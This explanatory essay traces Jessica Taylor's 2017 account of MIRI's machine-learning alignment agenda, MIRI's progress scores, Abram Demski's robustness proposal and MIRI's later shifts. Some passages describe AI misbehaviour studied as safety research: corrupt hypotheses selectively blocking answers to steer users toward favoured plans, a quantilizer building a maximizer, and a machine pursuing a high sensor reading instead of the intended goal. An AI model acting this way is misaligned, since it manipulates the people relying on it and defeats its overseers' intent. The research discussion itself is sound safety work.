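The alignment researcher Richard Ngo has since made a similar case for open-ended thinking in *Richard Ngo's Shortform*. Ngo says the most productive intellectual environments encourage unusual ideas, and gives the early LessWrong and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute as examples. He also thinks the same principles of agency apply at every scale, so evidence from economics, sociology and politics can improve technical work on alignment, an idea that none of Taylor's four agendas starts from.

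Taylor still saw three uses for research agendas. They give people problems to puzzle over, which can be a good introduction to the field. They can divide the overall problem in a way that reveals something important about it. They can also contain tractable problems so closely related to the whole that solving one changes how researchers see the rest. Logical induction did this for MIRI, which took the method's success with self-trust as some evidence that logical uncertainty is central to several other puzzles about intelligence.

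An agenda also makes it easier to notice when work isn't going well, a fourth use that Taylor doesn't mention. MIRI could compare its forecasts for error tolerance with the results because it had named the topic in advance and said how much progress it expected. Taylor could write her essay for much the same reason. A researcher who follows whatever seems most promising may well do better work, as Taylor believed she had, but other people can't check this as easily.

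### Research that outsiders can understand

When Taylor took on AAMLS, she saw the fact that outsiders could understand the work as a significant advantage, though not one of the main ones. Understandable research can bring more people into AI safety and earn researchers money and prestige. By 2017 she no longer thought researchers should give much weight to how understandable the work is when choosing what to do.

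One reason was that people outside alignment are worse at telling good alignment research from bad. Researchers who have to make their work understandable to those people are under pressure to do worse research, and they may start to confuse what impresses outsiders with what is good. The other reason was that she considered "mainstream" epistemology, the accepted ways of deciding what to believe, to be corrupt. She gives this reason one line and argues for it in a separate post, so the essay's case rests mainly on the first reason.

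That reason is most convincing for conceptual work. A mathematician who has never thought about alignment can check the proofs about logical induction, but will find it much harder to judge whether they make advanced AI any safer. Specialists may not be good at judging this either. If thinking hard is the main check on conceptual research, a small group with the same tastes can share a mistake for a long time.

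MIRI had already had a disagreement of this kind. In September 2016 the Open Philanthropy Project, one of its main funders, released reviews of several MIRI papers. MIRI described the reviews as "generally quite critical". The funder also had reservations about the agent foundations agenda, which Taylor uses as her example of research with a clear sense of what a good solution looks like. The reviewers may have lacked the discernment Taylor described, or they may have noticed something that MIRI's researchers had not. We can't use her argument to tell which, because it would be the same reason to discount outside criticism in either case.

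A field also attracts fewer new researchers when the people in it stop trying to explain their work. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* quotes David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, as saying that until quite recently most academics regarded alignment as "very fringe". A few established academics, including Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell, had introduced the subject to mainstream machine learning researchers. Their success suggests that some people can explain the field while others do research that is hard to explain, which is close to what Taylor recommended. But it also suggests that someone has to explain it, and Abram Demski, another MIRI researcher, later argued for work that machine learning researchers could use.

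Taylor still rated being understandable as weakly positive overall. She planned to do research that was good by her own standards and work out how to explain it afterwards.

### What Taylor kept

Taylor still recommended the AAMLS paper. She thought lists of problems and possible approaches were helpful for people who hadn't spent much time on AI safety, and she valued the paper's style of thinking even though it had proved difficult to develop further. She no longer organised her work around the eight problems, but she was still thinking about how people could use machine learning systems safely to reduce existential risk, and still using ideas from machine learning to think about alignment in general.

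She advised people with a machine learning background to start with problems from all four agendas and, while doing so, to try to form an "inside view", their own worked-out opinion of how to solve the whole alignment problem.

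## How MIRI and other researchers responded

Taylor's essay drew almost no direct reply. *Why I am not currently working on the AAMLS agenda* has three comments on GreaterWrong, two of them about a broken link. In the third, a reader exploring their own agenda thanks Taylor and calls the essay food for thought. One post and six comments elsewhere linked to it between 2017 and 2020, and four of those comments were written within five days in summer 2020. Most of the response came through MIRI's decisions about its staff and research plans, and through a post by a researcher who had just joined.

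### MIRI's scores

Before Taylor wrote her explanation, MIRI had scored its own progress in each research area from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable) in its spring 2017 strategy update. The table shows these scores, with MIRI's earlier forecasts in brackets.

| Research area | 2015 | 2016 | Forecast for 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical uncertainty | 5 (3) | 5 (5) | 2 |
| Decision theory | 3 (3) | 3 (3) | 3 |
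| Vingean reflection | 3 (3) | 4 (1) | 1 |
| Error tolerance | 1 (3) | 1 (3) | 1 |
| Value specification | 1 (1) | 2 (3) | 1 |

MIRI filed most AAMLS work under error tolerance and value specification. Error tolerance had already scored a low 1 in 2015, the year before the agenda existed. Value specification rose from 1 to 2 in the agenda's first year. MIRI's examples of that year's work were Taylor and Carey's posts on online learning and Taylor's analysis of how errors might spread through a group of people who consult one another. That 2 was the highest score under either heading, and it was partly for work that Taylor soon called a dead end.

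The time spent on write-ups, which MIRI partly blamed, doesn't explain much of the gap between areas, because the other three met or beat their 2016 forecasts. But Taylor may have lost more time than most, since she worked on the logical induction paper.

The scoring also favours research that produces one large result, because each score reflects only the largest result in an area. Ten modest results count the same as one. Logical induction, a single algorithm, was enough for a 5. Taylor reported understanding many of the AAMLS problems slightly better, which would barely raise a score.

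MIRI's leaders already expected little from these areas when Soares recorded the forecasts for 2017 on 21 March, about ten weeks before Taylor's essay. The forecasts combined how hard the problems looked with how many hours MIRI planned to spend on them, so a 1 could mean that the problems looked hard or that MIRI planned to spend few hours on them.

The timing is odd, because the same update made the agenda's premise look stronger. MIRI wrote that its shorter timelines shifted its attention towards cases where AGI shares features with present machine learning, which were the cases AAMLS was for. But MIRI planned to spend the year on new, exploratory directions, which it would keep private until at least late 2017, and to hire software engineers who could quickly build and test safety ideas related to machine learning.

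### The team leaves

Less than eight weeks after the essay, MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017) reported that Taylor and Patrick LaVictoire had left. They were two of the three researchers who had originally agreed to spend most of their time on the agenda. Marcello Herreshoff, Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Abram Demski had joined as researchers. MIRI said its research priorities had shifted somewhat, and linked the shift to both the arrivals and the departures.

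In 2016 MIRI's chief operating officer, Malo Bourgon, said that Demski and another recruit would focus more on agent foundations, and that he hoped the next couple of hires would work on the machine learning agenda.

In its review of 2017, published at the end of the following year, MIRI (2018) confirmed that it had reduced its focus on AAMLS. It still considered the problems highly important and returned to them regularly, but had found the work "less obviously tractable" than its other agendas. It said the AAMLS researchers had left on good terms for other projects. Their departure was the largest reason MIRI spent less than planned in 2017, just under $2.1 million against a central estimate of $2.25 million.

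The review contains no 2017 score for error tolerance or value specification because Scott Garrabrant had reorganised MIRI's research into new categories. In a fundraising post, MIRI (2017) placed most of the AAMLS agenda under one of these, "robust delegation", which is about handing a task to another agent, such as an AI system, that can be trusted with it. Robust delegation scored 4 for 2017, against a forecast of 1.

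The first result MIRI listed was progress on "tiling", the problem of how an agent can trust the successors it builds. That problem comes from the older work on Vingean reflection, so the list does not show a late success for AAMLS. Some of the other results were closer to Taylor's list. Demski, for example, had written about how to make an agent's goal keep referring to what people value, which is related to the problem of environmental goals. But MIRI never published a separate score for the agenda.

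Taylor's work outside the agenda had a clearer effect. MIRI named her post on benign induction as one of three pieces of writing that had prompted it to study "subsystem alignment", the problem of keeping the parts of an agent from working against the whole. This somewhat supports her belief that her other projects were worth more than further work on AAMLS.

### Demski's case for robustness

Demski linked to Taylor's essay in October 2017, in a LessWrong post proposing robustness as a path to AI alignment. He had been at MIRI full-time for about three months and was giving his own view, not the institute's.

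He starts from a simple method for making a safe machine, which is to have it choose the option x with the highest value V(x). The method fails for three reasons. Nobody can write down V. If V is slightly wrong, maximizing it can lead to a very bad result. And a real machine is part of the world it acts on, which is too large for it to model exactly, so nobody knows how to write its situation as a function to maximize.

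Demski called the corresponding research areas value learning, robust optimization and naturalized agency, and said that robust optimization was roughly the AAMLS agenda. He considered value learning the ultimate goal, but so confusing that researchers had made little progress on it. Naturalized agency was the furthest from that goal but had seen the most progress, especially through logical induction. Robust optimization was between them in both respects. Solving it might make a perfect V unnecessary, but Demski thought that working on naturalized agency first was plausibly the fastest way to clear up the confusion in the other two areas.

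This agrees with Taylor's complaint that AAMLS was "going for the throat". The complaint arguably applies even more strongly than Demski's ordering suggests, because environmental goals belong at least partly to value learning, the hardest area.

Taylor saw no clear standard for what would count as a solution. Demski proposed one in which a safety property states how well a system performs against an adversary with limited power to make it fail. Mathematically, the system has to do well in all the cases the adversary could choose, not just on average.

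His first example was quantilization, Taylor's 2015 method of picking at random from the best few per cent of actions. Suppose a machine has 1,000 possible actions, all equally likely under its starting distribution. An adversary makes one disastrous action look like the best. A machine that maximizes will choose the disaster every time, while one that picks from the top 1% will choose it one time in ten. More generally, picking from the top fraction q of actions makes any one action at most 1/q times as likely as before, so

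expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the starting distribution

wherever the adversary has hidden the harm. In the example, the chance of disaster rises from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, which is exactly the factor of 100 that the formula allows. The usual alternative is to list many possible utility functions, give each a probability and maximize the average. Demski thought this only moved the difficulty, because the designers would then have to get the probabilities right.

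One commenter doubted that the adversary helps, since describing the right class of adversaries may be about as hard as describing the right class of utility functions. That seems partly right. With quantilization, the designers only have to say that the starting distribution seldom picks bad actions, not which actions are bad. But they still need such a distribution, and Taylor and her colleagues had already found one hard to define.

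Another commenter asked about tasks that take many decisions. Suppose a task takes 100, and the starting distribution gets each one right half the time. A plan then needs only about 62 correct decisions to be in the top 1%. The probability of getting all 100 right is about 1 in 10³⁰, so a machine that reliably does this needs a q of about that size, and the formula then allows the harm to grow by a factor of 10³⁰. The commenter concluded that the starting distribution would have to be very close to the desired behaviour. This is probably the most serious objection to the example, because most useful tasks take many steps.

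Demski also listed problems with quantilizers. The designers can lower q to get better results, but they have no way to know when to stop. A quantilizer could also build a maximizer to do its job, which would be unusual today but might be ordinary in a world full of intelligent machines.

### One honest hypothesis in a hundred

Demski's other main example, the "consensus algorithm", was aimed at benign induction. He based it on KWIK learning, and it gives a probability only when all its leading hypotheses agree to within a small tolerance.

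Suppose there are 100 hypotheses, of which 99 are corrupt and one is honest. The honest one gives an event a 30% chance, and the tolerance is two percentage points. If the corrupt hypotheses all give 90%, the machine doesn't answer. It can answer only if their estimates are within two points of 30%, so a single honest hypothesis limits the error the other 99 can cause, even if they are coordinated.

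However, Demski pointed out that the corrupt hypotheses can block the honest one at any time. They could let the machine answer questions about plans they favour and block its answers about the alternatives, so its users might choose the favoured plans without receiving a false prediction.

Ordinary KWIK learning limits this kind of obstruction, because every disagreement eliminates at least one hypothesis. When hypotheses give probabilities, a single event can't show that 30% was right and 50% was wrong, so a corrupt hypothesis could obstruct for a long time before the evidence counted clearly against it.

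Demski thought a full solution would help with much more than prediction, since people could then ask a trustworthy predictor which ways of optimizing are safe. He hoped that ten more results like quantilization and the consensus algorithm might suggest a general criterion for robust optimization, much as one criterion had unified the results on logical uncertainty.

A reader described logical induction as a general method for letting experts watch over one another, with logic as just one application, but accepted that it doesn't solve benign induction.

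Demski also argued that adversaries had always been part of the theory of rational choice. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap, so a trickster can lead them back to the option they started with, leaving them with less money. A commenter replied that the trickster only makes the story vivid, and that the argument isn't about worst cases because acting on circular preferences wastes resources even if nobody exploits them. The commenter has a good point about the theory, but it doesn't affect the guarantee for quantilization.

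A larger weakness is that the proposal gives researchers very little direction. Demski admitted that it amounts to using "for all" in one's theorems. This specifies the form a theorem about environmental goals should take, but researchers would still have to define what it means for a sandwich to really be in the room.

### Research that machine learning researchers can use

Demski wanted alignment research to take a form that machine learning researchers would recognize, mainly because it does no good unless the people who build AGI use it, and those people were likely to come from machine learning. He pictured a pipeline from philosophy to mathematics to working systems, and thought MIRI had concentrated on the first step. Results about adversaries might be easier to turn into working systems, because machine learning already has many theorems that limit a learner's worst-case losses. Machine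 learning practitioners also know from overfitting, where a model fits its training data so closely that it does badly on new data, that one can optimize too hard.

This conflicts less than it seems to with Taylor's fourth conclusion, that researchers should not give much weight to whether outsiders understand their work. Taylor was worried about outsiders judging research, while Demski was thinking about outsiders using it. He also said alignment researchers should not choose a direction because it produces the most "consumable" results.

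Taylor and Demski differ on when to think about the audience. Taylor planned to do the research first and work out how to explain it later. If Demski is right, that may be too late, because an explanation can't turn a result into something an engineer can build with. Demski also had more faith in outside standards than Taylor, whose approach relies on the researcher's taste. He thought AI research improved when people began measuring progress with benchmarks instead of personal taste, even though benchmarks also encourage tricks that bring little insight.

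Demski got a little of the contact he wanted in the comments on his post. One reader pointed him to their own work on learning from untrusted data, and he replied that this was one of the cases he had wanted to think about more.

### Was the agenda about prosaic AI?

In the summer of 2020, an Effective Altruism Forum post about academic contributions to AI safety said that about half of MIRI's research since 2016 had gone to its machine learning agenda, apparently to cover the chance of "prosaic AGI". Christiano had introduced this term in November 2016 for AGI that people build without learning anything fundamentally new about intelligence. Prosaic alignment is the attempt to make such a system safe.

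A commenter replied that, as far as they knew from third-hand information, MIRI had never done much work on the agenda because the key researchers left. Rob Bensinger, who worked at MIRI, agreed. Citing the essay, he added that MIRI's researchers still looked at the problems occasionally but mostly didn't find them tractable enough to focus on heavily.

The order of events supports Bensinger's addition. By March 2017 MIRI had forecast little progress, and by June Taylor had explained why progress was slow. MIRI announced only later that she and LaVictoire had left. Their departure can't explain the slow progress in the first year, although it helps explain why nobody made a second serious attempt. Because they left, MIRI's judgment of the agenda's tractability was based mainly on that first year, when Taylor had spent much of her time on other things.

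Bensinger also denied that any of MIRI's major programmes, including AAMLS, had focused on prosaic alignment. He distinguished three claims: that prosaic alignment is feasible, that AGI may come from descendants of current machine learning, and that working with machine learning concepts can improve our understanding of alignment. AAMLS assumed some combination of the last two. He thought it also assumed that researchers would need deep new insights into intelligence to align an AGI.

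A commenter on *MIRI update and fundraising case*, which Soares posted in 2016, had described AAMLS in terms that sound more prosaic, as an agenda for a pessimistic scenario in which there is little time before AGI and the technology behind it is not much more principled than deep learning.

The two descriptions are compatible, because one is about how people will build AGI and the other is about what it will take to make it safe. AAMLS was largely about systems that could turn out to be prosaic. Taylor described them as "substantially similar to current machine learning systems". But she concluded that some of the problems are philosophically hard, which implies that making these systems safe would take new ideas. The forum post was therefore roughly right about the kind of systems AAMLS studied, but wrong about how MIRI hoped to align them.

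### MIRI's later changes of direction

MIRI's research after 2017 included a search for entirely new foundations for optimization. MIRI wanted to replace gradient descent, the method that trains neural networks through many small corrections, with something people could understand and align from the start. This was almost the reverse of AAMLS, in which researchers took powerful machine learning systems as given and studied how to use them safely.

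MIRI wrote in the 2017 review that its new work seemed to "give out its own guideposts" more than agent foundations did. In other words, researchers could more easily tell what to try next, which Taylor had found difficult with AAMLS. MIRI said this made the new work easier to hire for.

In December 2020, MIRI reported that Soares thought the research begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. Because MIRI had kept most of the work private, outsiders can't tell whether the problems were intractable or the methods were wrong. The result is still some evidence against choosing problems by how promising they feel, since MIRI's leaders had felt very good about these.

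In 2023 MIRI moved its main effort from research to policy and public communication, with the aim of getting governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. Its leaders thought that alignment researchers, including their own, had made little progress compared with what was needed and were very unlikely to finish in time. After the release of ChatGPT, they had also found the public and policymakers more receptive than expected.

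MIRI later dropped agent foundations too, which Taylor had given as an example of a more tractable agenda. In August 2024, Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that MIRI had eliminated its agent foundations team as part of the change in strategy, and that he had been out of a job for a little over a month. MIRI had changed its mind about how much time was left and what to do with it, so the team's closure doesn't show that the research had stalled. But MIRI had called AAMLS less obviously tractable than its other work, and within seven years of Taylor's essay it had given up most of that other work as well.

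### Taylor's later views

Taylor wrote about her time at MIRI again in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* (2021), a LessWrong post mostly about the culture there and at a related organisation, the Center for Applied Rationality. She counts reflective oracles (a tool for reasoning about agents that reason about each other) and logical induction among her best research. She doesn't mention AAMLS.

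The post gives two facts about research at MIRI that are not in the 2017 essay. The first is that, by Taylor's account, many researchers had secret projects, and she learned almost nothing about them. MIRI told her and others not to ask colleagues what they were working on. Instead, they were supposed to describe their projects to an executive, who could connect people doing similar work. Taylor doesn't say that this slowed the agenda, but the secrecy would have made it harder to find help with problems that nobody yet knew how to state.

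Taylor also didn't share the view of MIRI's leaders that human-level AI was likely to arrive soon. In 2016 she had argued for AAMLS partly on the grounds that AGI might come early. If she had come to think this unlikely, the agenda would have appealed to her less even if its problems had been easier.

In a later comment, Taylor wrote that MIRI had published much less good work since 2017, and that she doubted its private research was as good as its earlier public research. She still considered AI a long-term risk. By then she had broadened her idea of alignment research to include parts of philosophy and the humanities, and thought people would have to work across disciplines to come close to a solution. She thought MIRI was doing something useful by drawing attention to the difficulties, though she didn't expect it to solve them.

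Taylor has since set out a case that alignment is difficult, based on a model close to Yudkowsky's. She argues that such a model is useful even if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, because it helps people look for designs that avoid the main difficulties. She counts possible solutions, impossibility results, and arguments for difficulty as progress.

One difficulty she discusses is ontology identification, the problem of connecting a goal stated in human terms to the concepts a machine uses to represent the world. She and her colleagues met much the same obstacle in the sandwich example. She now adds that it also makes capable AGI somewhat harder to build. If so, developers may have to solve part of it just to make their systems work, but a machine could have an excellent concept of a sandwich and still pursue a high reading on the scale.
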